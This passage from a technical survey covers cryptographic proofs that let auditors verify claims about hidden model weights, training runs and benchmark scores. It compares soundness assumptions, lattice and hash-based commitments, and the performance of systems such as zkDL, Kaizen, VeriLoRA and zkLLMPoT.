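The earlier results for SNARGs in the quantum model were non-adaptive, so they didn't cover a developer who chooses its claim after studying the hash function. *How to Prove Post-Quantum Security for Succinct Non-Interactive Reductions* (Chiesa, Di and colleagues, 2025) obtains adaptive security with an extractor that doesn't rewind. The result covers hash-based *reductions*, which turn one claim into a simpler claim to be proved later. An ordinary proof is the special case in which nothing remains to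 be proved. Developers use reductions to join the proofs of many steps.

This is the best available combination for claims about hidden weights, since it gives adaptive soundness, extraction and quantum security for all of NP. It still assumes an ideal hash function. The attacks on Fiat–Shamir that use malicious circuits need only an ordinary computer, and a security proof in the quantum model doesn't rule them out.

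### Adaptive soundness without an ideal hash function

Without that idealisation, the adaptively sound schemes for all of NP need indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). *Adaptive Security in SNARGs via iO and Lossy Functions* (Waters and Zhandry, 2024) removed the additional need to assume that discrete logarithms or factoring are hard, leaving iO as the weakest assumption.

According to *Candidate Obfuscation via Oblivious LWE Sampling* (2022), Jain, Lin and Sahai's iO construction relies on pairings, LWE, a related problem with noisy equations, and a very simple pseudorandom generator. A quantum computer would break the pairings, and counterexamples by Hopkins and colleagues weaken some of the alternatives.

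Evasive LWE has also become a less reliable assumption. Its *private-coin* variants hide some of the random numbers used to generate the problem, while its *public-coin* variants reveal them to the attacker. *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* (Döttling, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives counterexamples to every known private-coin variant. Mathialagan and Vaikuntanathan, who worked on that paper, had also worked on the adaptively sound schemes for UP.

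*Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* includes an attack on a circular variant that researchers had considered a safe public-coin assumption. Another attack affects ordinary public-coin evasive LWE, but only with unnatural parameters. A counterexample to a general assumption doesn't necessarily break every scheme that uses it, but each scheme then needs a narrower assumption that the counterexample doesn't cover.

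Some lattice-based SNARKs avoid both iO and ideal hash functions by using a knowledge assumption: roughly, that anyone who outputs LWE equations must know the secret. A natural way to produce such equations is to choose the secret and the small errors first, then compute the results. But a quantum computer can use *quantum oblivious sampling* to produce them without learning the secret, which contradicts the assumption, though LWE itself could remain hard. *Quantum Oblivious LWE Sampling and Insecurity of Standard Model Lattice-Based SNARKs* (2025) points out that a series of security analyses had relied on a variant of this assumption.

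So for hidden weights, an auditor who wants both properties currently has to accept an ideal hash function or an assumption with little support.

### Hash-based proofs and their parameters

Most quantum-safe proof systems in use are hash-based. In many of them, the prover commits to a long table of a polynomial's values, and the auditor has to check that the table is close to the values of such a polynomial. To save work, the prover combines many tables using random coefficients, so that only the combined table needs testing.

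A *proximity gap* is a guarantee that if one of the tables is far from every suitable polynomial, their combination will almost certainly be far from every one too. The distance at which the guarantee applies determines how many positions the auditor must check.

Suppose each table has four times as many entries as the polynomial has coefficients. Proven bounds cover tables with up to about half their entries wrong. The strongest conjectures extended this to almost three quarters. Each random check would then miss the error with probability about ¼ instead of ½, so 64 checks would give the same security as 128. Proofs based on these conjectures can therefore be about half as long.

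Many systems base their security levels on conjectures, and some of the strongest have turned out to be false, according to a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*. A false conjecture removes the reason to believe the advertised security level, even though it doesn't provide a method for forging proofs. An auditor should ask for parameters that rely only on proven bounds and accept the longer proofs.

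The hash function can be another weak point. Many systems use *algebraic* hash functions such as Poseidon because they take far fewer equations to prove than SHA-256. But these functions have more mathematical structure, and cryptographers have studied them for less time. a16z crypto has no confidence in their security, though it has an interest in the comparison because it develops a competing lattice-based system.

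### Lattice commitments and Lattice Jolt

A lattice commitment multiplies each number in a list by a public number and adds the results modulo a fixed number. If the public numbers are 1, 10 and 31 and the modulus is 97, the commitment to the list (2, 3, 1) is 2 + 30 + 31 = 63. The list (6, 3, 4) has the same commitment, since 6 + 30 + 124 = 160, which is 63 modulo 97. To open a commitment to a second list, a developer must find a list of small numbers, not all zero, whose commitment is zero. In this example that list is (4, 0, 3), the difference between the two lists.

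This is easy with three numbers. With many more numbers and hundreds of such sums at once, it becomes the *short integer solution* (SIS) problem, which researchers believe is hard even for quantum computers. Without the restriction to small numbers, anyone could solve the equations. If the developer adds enough small random numbers to the list, the commitment is nearly uniformly distributed whatever the weights are, so it hides them however much computing power an attacker has.

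*Module-SIS* is a version of SIS in which the public numbers follow a pattern, which makes the commitments smaller and faster to compute. Ahmadi, Eghlidos and colleagues (2025), in *A Lattice-based Designated Verifier zkSNARK from Standard Assumptions*, use it to build a SNARK with adaptive knowledge soundness. They prove it secure in the random oracle model. Only an auditor with a secret key can check the SNARK's proofs. Its public parameters are a tenth the size of those in earlier work, but its proofs are 2.5 times as long.

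In September 2026, a16z crypto, the research arm of a venture capital firm, released *Lattice Jolt*. It proves that an ordinary computer program ran correctly, so developers don't have to write equations by hand. A new polynomial commitment based on Module-SIS, called *Akita*, replaces the elliptic-curve commitment of the earlier version. The developer makes these claims for it:

- 128 bits of security
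- Proofs under 100 KB, compared with 200 to 600 KB or more for other quantum-safe systems of this kind
- More than 2 million processor cycles proven per second on a laptop, or more than 10 million with the laptop's graphics chip
- A proving cost of roughly 10,000 times the cost of running the program

The figures come from a16z crypto's own announcement. The released version also lacked zero-knowledge, which a16z crypto said a companion paper would add. Without it, a proof could leak the weights even to someone with an ordinary computer.

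### The lattice attacks of 2026

*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, August 2026) claimed a fast quantum algorithm that would also have solved LWE. Such an algorithm would have undermined the delegation schemes for public training runs and the LWE-based proof for Kilian's protocol.

Within two weeks, *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) proved that it can't work. The algorithm effectively uses only the top third of the bits in certain measured values, and these contain too little information about the secret. Simon posted a revised version on 8 October, but Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their result by 11 October, according to an update that day to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

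A second result is more relevant to Lattice Jolt. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by AI, for some of the patterned lattices that Module-SIS and Module-LWE use. Such a lattice has k patterned blocks, each of size n, and k is called its *rank*. For a fixed rank, the running time is n^O(log n), according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG is a group of cryptographers, several of whom Anthropic had briefed.

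This growth is much slower than exponential. Leaving out the constants, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2^64 to 2^100 when n goes from 256 to 1,024, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^1024. But the exponent also grows with the rank, and the constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the encryption and signature standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The older attacks on these standards require less computation.

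Cryptographers differed over how to describe the result. Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that, if the result is correct, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson said that the effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on the rank. Ryan said more firmly in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography. Vaikuntanathan told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the attack would matter only with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

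CIRG estimated the resources the attack needs against the two standards, but Akita has its own parameters. An auditor who wants to rely on Akita for decades needs a separate estimate, especially since CIRG expects the attack to improve. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on lattices without the pattern, so the schemes that use plain LWE are unaffected.

CIRG also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. For an audit, the developer could publish a hash-based and a lattice-based commitment to the weights, and prove each claim about weights that open both. Opening the pair to different weights would require breaking both schemes. However, the weights stay secret only if both commitments hide them.

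### Assumptions behind the machine-learning systems

The sumcheck protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. An auditor of a system built from sumchecks therefore mainly has to examine the polynomial commitment and the hash function.

| System | Main components | Soundness relies on | Known quantum attack on soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Plonk-style proofs with KZG commitments | Pairings and an ideal hash function | Yes |
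| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Sumchecks, recursion and hash-based commitments | An ideal hash function | None known |
| Garg and colleagues | A simulated computation among several parties, combined with a SNARK | A hash function and the SNARK's own assumption | Only if the SNARK uses elliptic curves |
| ZKBoost | Secret random values shared between prover and verifier | Usually noisy linear equations modulo 2 | None known |
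| Liang and colleagues, zkComposer | Polynomial commitments | The chosen commitment and an ideal hash function | Yes with elliptic curves, none known with hash functions |
| Lattice Jolt (general programs) | Sumchecks and Akita | Module-SIS and an ideal hash function | None that is practical |

South and colleagues' system can move to a quantum-safe commitment without changing the claim about the score. Its proofs would become longer, and the developer would have to commit to the weights again before the auditor picks the next test set.

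## Systems that prove training steps

To prove a process claim, a developer has to cover every update in the run. The work this takes depends on how many equations each update needs and how the developer joins the updates. An update took four equations in the one-weight model. In a neural network it can take billions, but most come from a few large matrix products, which sumchecks can prove efficiently. The other operations are awkward to prove, even though they are easy to compute.

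### One update of a small network

An example network takes one number x, passes it through two hidden units and outputs a prediction p. The hidden units apply *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The input x is 1, the correct answer y is 2, the weights are W₁ = (3, −2) and W₂ = (1, 1), and the learning rate is 1.

| Phase | Rule | Result | Type of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
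| Forward | z = x · W₁ | (3, −2) | Matrix product |
| Forward | a = ReLU(z) | (3, 0) | Non-linear |
| Forward | p = a · W₂ | 3 | Matrix product |
| Loss | e = p − y | 1 | Subtraction |
| Backward | Gradient of W₂ = e · a | (3, 0) | Matrix product |
| Backward | Gradient of a = e · W₂ | (1, 1) | Matrix product |
| Backward | Gradient of z = gradient of a, set to 0 where z is negative | (1, 0) | Non-linear |
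| Backward | Gradient of W₁ = x · gradient of z | (1, 0) | Matrix product |
| Update | W₁ − its gradient | (2, −2) | Subtraction |
| Update | W₂ − its gradient | (−2, 1) | Subtraction |

With a batch of examples, x, z and a become matrices. A typical layer needs three matrix products, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so an update takes about three times as many multiplications as running the model on the same batch.

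The update uses the gradient of the loss but not the loss itself. For squared error, that gradient is just p − y. For language models, computing it usually requires *softmax*, which turns raw scores into probabilities using exponentials and a division.

The last phase is simple in plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with an optimiser such as AdamW, which also keeps running averages for every weight and divides by a square root. This adds non-linear operations for each weight.

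### Proving a ReLU with bits

Modulo 97, −2 is the same number as 95, so an equation can't directly express "z is negative". The developer can instead write z in binary, with a fourth bit for the sign:

z = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ − 8b₃.

This covers the numbers from −8 to 7. For z = 3, the bits b₀ to b₃ are 1, 1, 0, 0. For z = −2 they are 0, 1, 1, 1, since 2 + 4 − 8 = −2. The sign bit b₃ is 1 exactly when z is negative, so both non-linear rows of the table become multiplications:

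- a = (1 − b₃) · z
- gradient of z = (1 − b₃) · gradient of a

The developer also has to prove that each bit b is 0 or 1 by showing that b(b − 1) = 0 modulo 97. Otherwise it could pass off −2 as the positive number 95 by setting b₀ = 95 and the other bits to 0. This b₀ fails the equation because 95 · 94 = 6 modulo 97. If every bit is 0 or 1 and b₃ = 0, z can't exceed 7.

*zkDL*, by Sun, Bai and colleagues, uses this method for neural networks. The same bits prove that the developer rounded correctly after each multiplication, but the developer has to commit to dozens of bits for every ReLU.

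### Lookup tables

Bits are less convenient for exponentials or for tanh, another common non-linear function. A *lookup argument* proves that every entry in a secret list also appears in a public table. If the table pairs each possible input with its correct output, this proves that the developer applied the function correctly.

ReLU can serve as the example again, with a table for the inputs −2 to 3. After the developer has committed to its inputs and outputs, the auditor picks a random number α, here 10, and each pair (x, y) becomes the single number x + αy. Modulo 97, the table is then

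95, 96, 0, 11, 22, 33.

Suppose the developer used ReLU three times, on 3, −2 and 3. Its secret list is 33, 95, 33. It commits to how often it used each table entry: twice for 33, once for 95 and never for the others. The auditor picks another random number β, and a sumcheck proves that

Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ),

where the sᵢ are the secret entries, the tⱼ are the table entries and the mⱼ are the counts. With β = 5, the left side is 1/38 + 1/3 + 1/38. Modulo 97, these fractions are 23, 65 and 23, which add up to 14. The right side is 2/38 + 1/3, which is also 14.

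If the developer claims that ReLU(−2) is −2, the pair becomes −2 − 20 = −22 = 75, which is not in the table. The term 1/(β + 75) then has no counterpart on the right, and the two sides agree for only a few values of β. If β = 2, even an honest developer would have to divide by zero for the entry 95. Practical systems use a prime so large that β is unlikely to take any of these values.

A table has to list every possible input, so it can become too large. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*, solve this for exponentials by splitting the input into digits. In decimal notation, for example,

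e^(−347) = e^(−300) · e^(−40) · e^(−7),

so three tables of ten entries replace one table of 1,000. Their system splits each softmax input into five parts and looks up each part in a table of 65,536 entries.

### From logistic regression to neural networks

According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, the early systems VeriML and zkMLaaS proved only randomly sampled iterations of a training run. They could therefore miss a single false step. In 2023, Garg and colleagues covered the complete training of a logistic regression. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, credits them with formulating the notion of a zero-knowledge proof of training.

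Sun and colleagues then moved to neural networks, testing one with eight hidden layers and about 10 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, using one A100 GPU. In their system, the developer commits to the input and output of every ReLU. After that, the developer doesn't have to prove the layers and updates in order, and can prove many operations of the same kind together.

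The one-weight model illustrates this. Its two updates computed the gradients 1 · 94 = 94 and 2 · 2 = 4. With a random number r, a single equation checks both:

(1 · 94 − 94) + r · (2 · 2 − 4) = 0.

If the developer had committed to 50 as the second gradient, the left side would be −46r, which is zero only when r = 0. If both gradients were wrong, at most one value of r would make the errors cancel. zkDL applies the same idea to whole matrices.

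The following figures are averages per update, for batches of 64 images:

| Updates proved together | Proving time | Commitments | Proof | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one layer at a time) | 49 s | 750 kB | 85 kB | 46 s |
| 1 | 6.2 s | 270 kB | 12 kB | 6.3 s |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 61 kB | 0.88 kB | 0.84 s |
| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.033 kB | 0.19 s |

Sun and colleagues explain the slow verification by its mostly sequential steps, which make poor use of a GPU.

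Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, links training updates recursively, with each proof also showing that the previous one is valid, so the auditor needs to check only the last. They report that proving takes 15 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, on batches of 16. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasts. Generic recursive proofs would take 24 times as long to produce, or about six hours per iteration.

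### Under a second or 15 minutes

The reported times for zkDL and Kaizen differ by a factor of about 1,000, although their models have similar numbers of parameters. Part of the difference arises because models with similar parameter counts can require very different amounts of computation. zkDL's network uses each weight once per image, while Kaizen's VGG-11 consists mostly of *convolutions*, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the image. Assuming standard layer sizes and 32 × 32 pixel images, which is consistent with its parameter count, VGG-11 needs about 150 million multiplications per image in the forward pass, compared with about 10 million for zkDL's network. Kaizen uses a smaller batch, which reduces the gap to roughly four times as much computation to prove per iteration.

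A larger part comes from averaging the proving time over several updates. zkDL needs less than a second per update only if the developer proves at least 16 updates together. Proving a single update takes about 6 seconds, even with all its layers combined.

The proofs also cover different amounts of the run. zkDL gives the auditor a separate proof for each block of updates. For a block of 1,024 updates, the commitments take up about 9 MB and verification takes more than three minutes. Both totals grow with each additional block. The developer could put the whole run into one block, but would have to keep every intermediate state of the model until the end. Kaizen's 15 minutes include absorbing the previous proof, so the auditor does the same amount of work after 100,000 updates as after 1,024. Differences in hardware and commitment schemes also affect the comparison, but the published figures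 don't show how much.

A developer who wants to convince one auditor about a short training run may prefer zkDL's approach. Spending more time on proving makes sense when many people will check the proof.

### Recurrent networks

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) combines lookup arguments with recursion to prove the training of recurrent networks, which read a text one character at a time and carry a hidden state from each character to the next. The network uses the same weights at every character, so the backward pass must go back through the text and sum the gradients from each position. A proof that checked each position separately could miss a false hidden state passed between positions.

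SUMMER proves the matrix products with sumchecks, and tanh and softmax with lookups. It then uses Merkle trees to fold the commitments and proofs of successive updates into one. For a network with 12 million parameters, proving takes 70.1 seconds per iteration. The final proof is 165 kB and takes 20 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of iterations. Li and Fan report that SUMMER is 8.5 times faster than a standard incrementally verifiable scheme and uses 11.6 times less memory. SUMMER's 70 seconds and Kaizen's 15 minutes are for networks that do different computations, so the ratio between them doesn't measure progress between the two systems.

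### Fine-tuning large models

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls *parameter-efficient fine-tuning* the natural starting point for training proofs, because it trains only a small addition to the model. The most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while B and A with a rank of 8 contain 65,536 together.

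Freezing weights reduces the work of proving a training step less than one might expect from the number of weights frozen. The developer does not have to prove the gradients and updates for those weights, but still has to prove a forward pass through the whole model and a backward pass that carries the error through its layers.

VeriLoRA proves all three phases for models of up to 13 billion parameters, applying LoRA to one kind of matrix in each layer. Liao and colleagues measured one update with a single training example on an A100 GPU:

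| | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | OPT, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Proving | 122 s | 249 s |
| Computing the commitments | 156 s | 554 s |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |
| Verification | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |

The developer could presumably reuse most of the commitments, since the frozen weights don't change. Liao and colleagues estimate that proving is about three orders of magnitude slower than training. But in their figures for the smaller model, where the plain update takes 0.89 seconds, proving is about 140 times slower, or 310 times with the commitments included.

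These times look short because the batch contained only one example. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples, proving a modest fine-tuning run of the 13-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 updates of 16 examples each, would take about 46 days. VeriLoRA also produces a separate set of proofs for every update instead of combining them into one.

VeriLoRA covers plain gradient descent, while fine-tuning usually uses AdamW. The paper describes no sub-proof for the normalisation in each layer of the models, which involves dividing by a square root. It also describes no check that the softmax outputs add up to 1, and without one a developer could multiply all of them by the same factor. The code is public, so an auditor can look there for both checks.

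*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also covers only small additions to a model. It requires the run to start from public weights, which rules out a hidden earlier training stage.

Some systems prove only one property of each update. In *differentially private* training, the developer limits the influence of each example by capping the size of its gradient and adding random noise. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that the developer did both at each step. According to Liang and colleagues, such a proof takes around 100 hours on CIFAR-10. Like a training seed, the noise has to come from a source that the developer doesn't control.

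### Training inside a virtual machine

All of these systems use equations designed for a particular kind of model. In *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation*, Ray and El Jazmi (2025) instead write the training code as an ordinary program and run it in a virtual machine that proves that each instruction was executed correctly. They have in mind a customer who pays a provider for training and worries that the provider will skip steps to save money.

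Their proofs are *STARKs*, which rely on hash functions and therefore have no known weakness to quantum computers. Ray and El Jazmi state that proving time grows in proportion to the length of the computation, while verification time grows only with its logarithm. A developer can change the model by changing the program, without designing new equations, but the proof has to cover every instruction the machine executes, including those that only move data around. A system designed to prove matrix products directly can skip most of this work.

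### A run of 100,000 iterations

The work for the developer grows with the number of iterations in every system that proves the training process, as Tan and colleagues point out. The published times can therefore be scaled up to a full run:

| System | Proving time per iteration | Proving time for 100,000 iterations | Verification for 100,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, blocks of 1,024 | 0.86 s | 24 hours | 5.3 hours |
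| SUMMER | 70.1 s | 81 days | 20 ms |
| VeriLoRA, 13 billion parameters, without commitments | 249 s | 289 days | 4.3 days |
| Kaizen | 15 min | 2.9 years | 130 ms |

At 15 minutes per step, Kaizen would take about 25,000 hours to prove a run of 100,000 training steps. With batches of 16, that run would process 1.6 million images, or 32 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which is a realistic length for a small image classifier.

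The figure of 2.9 years is pessimistic because it assumes that one machine proves the iterations one after another. Training takes far less time than proving and provides the weights before and after every iteration. The developer could then prove many iterations in parallel and merge the proofs in a tree, a form of recursion that Abbaszadeh and colleagues also tested. With 1,000 machines, the 25,000 hours would shrink to about a day, plus the time for merging. The total cost of the machines would stay the same. Storing all the intermediate weights at four bytes each would take 4 TB. Larger batches could also reduce the number of iterations, though each would take longer to prove. Newer provers and better hardware should reduce the time further.

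In other respects, the figure is based on favorable assumptions. The model has only 10 million parameters, training uses plain gradient descent, and the arithmetic uses scaled whole numbers instead of the floating-point numbers that GPUs normally use. The developer also proves only the final run, not the earlier trial runs. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques.

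### What the soundness statements cover

zkDL's theorem concerns a live conversation, which convinces only the auditor who takes part in it. If any operation in the training is wrong, an auditor who follows the protocol accepts with only negligible probability. The developer has to commit to all its values before the auditor asks random questions, so it can't adapt its claim to them. The theorem needs no ideal hash function, and the public parameters are random group elements that involve no secret.

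VeriLoRA uses Fiat–Shamir, and Liao and colleagues analyse it in the random oracle model. They add up the error probabilities of the individual checks but don't account for how many hashes a dishonest developer could try. With a prime of around 2^254, this has little practical effect. They also don't distinguish between claims fixed in advance and claims chosen later, but the difference matters little in the random oracle model.

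Neither soundness statement includes an extractor. Both systems use Pedersen-style commitments, which are consistent with any set of weights, so plain soundness guarantees nothing about what the developer did. Their opening proofs are of a type that normally allows extraction, so the complete systems probably have knowledge soundness, but an auditor should still ask for a theorem that establishes it.

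Kaizen and SUMMER prove statements about a committed dataset and model, which the developer may choose as late as the last iteration. They therefore need knowledge soundness even for statements the developer chooses. Recursion also requires this property, because the security argument has to recover each earlier proof from the proof that incorporates it. The recursive circuit has to compute a real hash function, so the argument must also assume that the inner proofs remain sound when that function replaces an ideal one.

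The guarantee of Garg and colleagues' system depends on which SNARK the developer chooses, as does the need for a common reference string (CRS). Ray and El Jazmi's STARKs need no secret setup, but the security of a non-interactive version relies on treating the hash function as ideal. Both systems hide the training data, so an auditor again needs knowledge soundness that holds even for claims chosen after the CRS or hash function is fixed.

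In most of these systems, the developer supplies both the data and the randomness. In zkDL, the parties agree on the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps, but the developer provides the starting weights and the batches. In VeriLoRA, the developer draws each batch and initialises the small matrices at random, with no check on either choice. A public seed would stop the developer from choosing the randomness, if the proof also included the equations that derive the batches and the starting weights from that seed.

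The training procedure itself stays public, because the auditor needs it to verify the proof. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes, many companies treat that procedure as a trade secret, so a developer may be reluctant to use such a proof even if it had the resources to produce one.

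## Systems that prove evaluation results

To prove a test score, a developer only has to run the finished model, so the length of the training run doesn't matter. The proof must cover a forward pass for every test question, the marking of the answers and the adding up of the marks, but no backward passes or optimiser steps.

### From forward passes to a score

Sumchecks and lookups prove a forward pass just as they do for training. For a multiple-choice question, the pass ends with a score for each option, and the model's answer is the option with the highest score. South and colleagues prove which score is highest with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0.

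Suppose the scores for options A to D are 4, 9, 7 and 2, and the developer claims that the maximum m is 9. It subtracts m − 1 = 8 from every score and applies ReLU:

(−4, 1, −1, −6) → (0, 1, 0, 0).

It then proves that every result is 0 or 1, so no score exceeds m, and that at least one result is 1, so some score equals m. A developer who prefers option C might claim that the maximum is 7. The results would be (0, 3, 1, 0), which fails the first check because 3 is neither 0 nor 1. Claiming 10 would produce only zeros, which fails the second check.

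These results can also be used to mark the question. If B is correct, the answer key is (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying each result by the matching entry in the key and adding the products gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But a model that gives all four options the same score produces (1, 1, 1, 1) and earns a mark on every question, so the scoring rule has to handle ties, for example by giving no mark unless the results add up to exactly 1.

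South and colleagues describe three ways to combine the proofs for many questions:

- The developer publishes every answer with its proof. This is the cheapest option, and for a small network tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the whole package is under 100 MB. However, a competitor could train a copy of the model on the published answers.
- The developer makes a further proof that all the individual proofs are valid, and publishes it with the answers. This takes much more computation and is mainly useful on a blockchain.
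- The further proof also covers the marking, and the developer publishes only the score.

In each case, the auditor must check that all the proofs refer to the same commitment to the weights and that every question appears exactly once. A model that gets 700 out of 1,000 questions right scores 70 percent. If the developer could leave out 200 of the questions the model got wrong, the score would rise to 87.5 percent, and every remaining proof would still be valid.

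### From small classifiers to language models

zkCNN, from 2021, could already prove the accuracy of image classifiers as well as single predictions, but only for convolutional networks. South and colleagues then built what they describe as the first general framework for proving evaluations. It accepts any model in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, and they tested it on models ranging from linear regression to a small language model.

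The system's generality required a lot of time and storage. Proving a single inference of that language model, a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes). The proof was only 0.7 MB, but the *proving key*, the part of the public parameters that the developer needs to make proofs, took up 219 GB. South and colleagues found that the size of this key was their main constraint.

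Two other systems from 2024 are ZKML, which translates many kinds of model into equations for a general proof system, and zkLLM, which uses methods designed for language models and runs on a GPU. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) tried to combine the advantages of both in *ZKTorch*, which breaks a model down into basic operations such as matrix products and table lookups, and has a specialised proof for each. It then *folds* proofs of the same kind into one by adding them together with random coefficients, so that an error in any of them almost certainly remains visible in the sum.

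Earlier folding methods added one proof at a time. ZKTorch can fold proofs in pairs, then fold the results in pairs, so many processor cores can work at once. For GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, this reduced the proving time from 8,663 to 1,398 seconds. For LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, proving inference on a single token took 2,646 seconds on a server with 4 TB of memory. This is slightly less time than South and colleagues needed for a model 28,000 times smaller, though the hardware may have differed. Verification took 100 seconds, far longer than running the model on one token.

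ZKTorch also shows that a proven score can differ from the one a developer would normally report. The proof covers a version of the model that calculates with scaled whole numbers, and rounding changes some answers. The image classifier ResNet-50 scored 76.04 percent in this version and 76.46 percent in the reference version. The differences were small for all the models tested, but an auditor with a strict pass mark should specify which version has to reach it.

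Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, attempted a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Converting it to whole numbers increased its size from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. Wang timed individual components but reports no measured time for a complete forward pass. On a desktop computer, with an input of 24 tokens, one softmax took 11 hours to prove and one matrix product took 57 hours. The proofs are only 32 to 36 kB and take about a third of a second to check.

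About 95 percent of the time for the matrix product went into the part that concerns the weights, and Wang proposes reusing this part for later inputs. That would be risky because the part depends on z, a random number whose powers are used to compress each matrix. A developer who reuses this part knows z before computing the next product and can add errors that cancel out, as in the earlier forgery of Freivalds' matrix check. An auditor should insist on a new z for each proof, even though this loses the time saved by reuse.

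*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for proving the computation of a network with M operations on n × n matrices in time proportional to M · n². The proof's length and the verification time grow only with the logarithm of M · n. Doubling n therefore makes proving take four times as long, whereas multiplying the matrices by the textbook method takes eight times as long. The method also hides the network's architecture. This protects trade secrets, but it prevents the auditor from checking that the developer's circuit isn't one of the malicious ones that defeat Fiat–Shamir.

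Much recent work is about proving answers given to users rather than test scores. Qu, Sun and colleagues designed *zkGPT* to stop providers from secretly using a smaller model to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system meant to prevent the same kind of substitution, and suggests that such proofs could also help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. A proof that a committed model gave a certain answer can serve as proof of one item in an evaluation, so progress on these systems also reduces the computation needed to prove scores.

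The company Attestable reports the fastest published speeds. Several former employees of StarkWare, a blockchain company that specialises in such proofs, founded it in July 2025, according to Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv*. For Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, Attestable reports 53 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for a text of 16,000 tokens, and 77 for a batch of four shorter texts. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB and take 0.16 to 0.65 seconds to check.

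Nobody outside Attestable can confirm these figures yet. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of the announcement by the IT firm noze, notes that the company calls them alpha results and has released nothing that would let others repeat the measurements. Attestable has not published the total proving time or the memory required. It claims 100 bits of security and resistance to quantum computers but does not name the proof system or give a soundness analysis, so an auditor cannot tell what assumptions the proofs rely on, or whether they are sound when the developer chooses the claim.

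| System | What the developer proves | Proving time | Proof size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters, one inference | 46 min | 0.7 MB | Not stated |
| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters, 1 token | 44 min | 22.9 MB | Server with 64 threads |
| Wang | DeepSeek-V3, one matrix product for 24 tokens | 57 hours | 32–36 kB | Desktop computer |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters, 16,000 tokens | Not published (53 tokens per second) | 4.35–7.92 MiB | One H100 |
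| Liang and colleagues | 13-billion-parameter model, 512 tokens | 131 s (estimate) | 17–20 MiB for models a tenth the size | One A100 |

### An audit with zkLLMPoT

The system in the last row, zkLLMPoT from October 2026, was designed specifically for audits. Although its name refers to a proof of training, it proves an outcome claim. An audit with it goes as follows:

1. The auditor fixes the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores. The developer turns the architecture and the rule into a circuit.
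2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them.
4. The developer runs the model and commits to the score and to the output of every layer.
5. Starting from the score, the developer proves one layer at a time. Each sumcheck reduces a claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input and another about its weights.
6. The auditor checks that each layer's input claim is the same as the output claim for the layer before it, so that the separate proofs form one forward pass.
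7. The developer opens the commitments at the points where claims remain. The auditor computes the lookup tables itself, because a developer who supplied a false table could change what the network computes.
8. The auditor accepts if every check passes and the score is in the acceptable range.

The developer's circuit in step 1 needs the same caution as any other. An auditor should generate its own copy from the published architecture.

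The standard score is the *loss*, which measures how well the model predicts each next token of a text. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical papers reduced the average loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. The model typically gave the correct token a 27 percent chance before this training (e^−1.32) and a 37 percent chance afterwards. An auditor could set the acceptable range between the two values to test a claim that a model had specialised in biomedicine. The same training made the model worse at predicting its original texts, which a test on biomedical texts alone would miss.

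For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a sequence of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on an A100 GPU. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer does this only once per model. Verification takes less than half a second.

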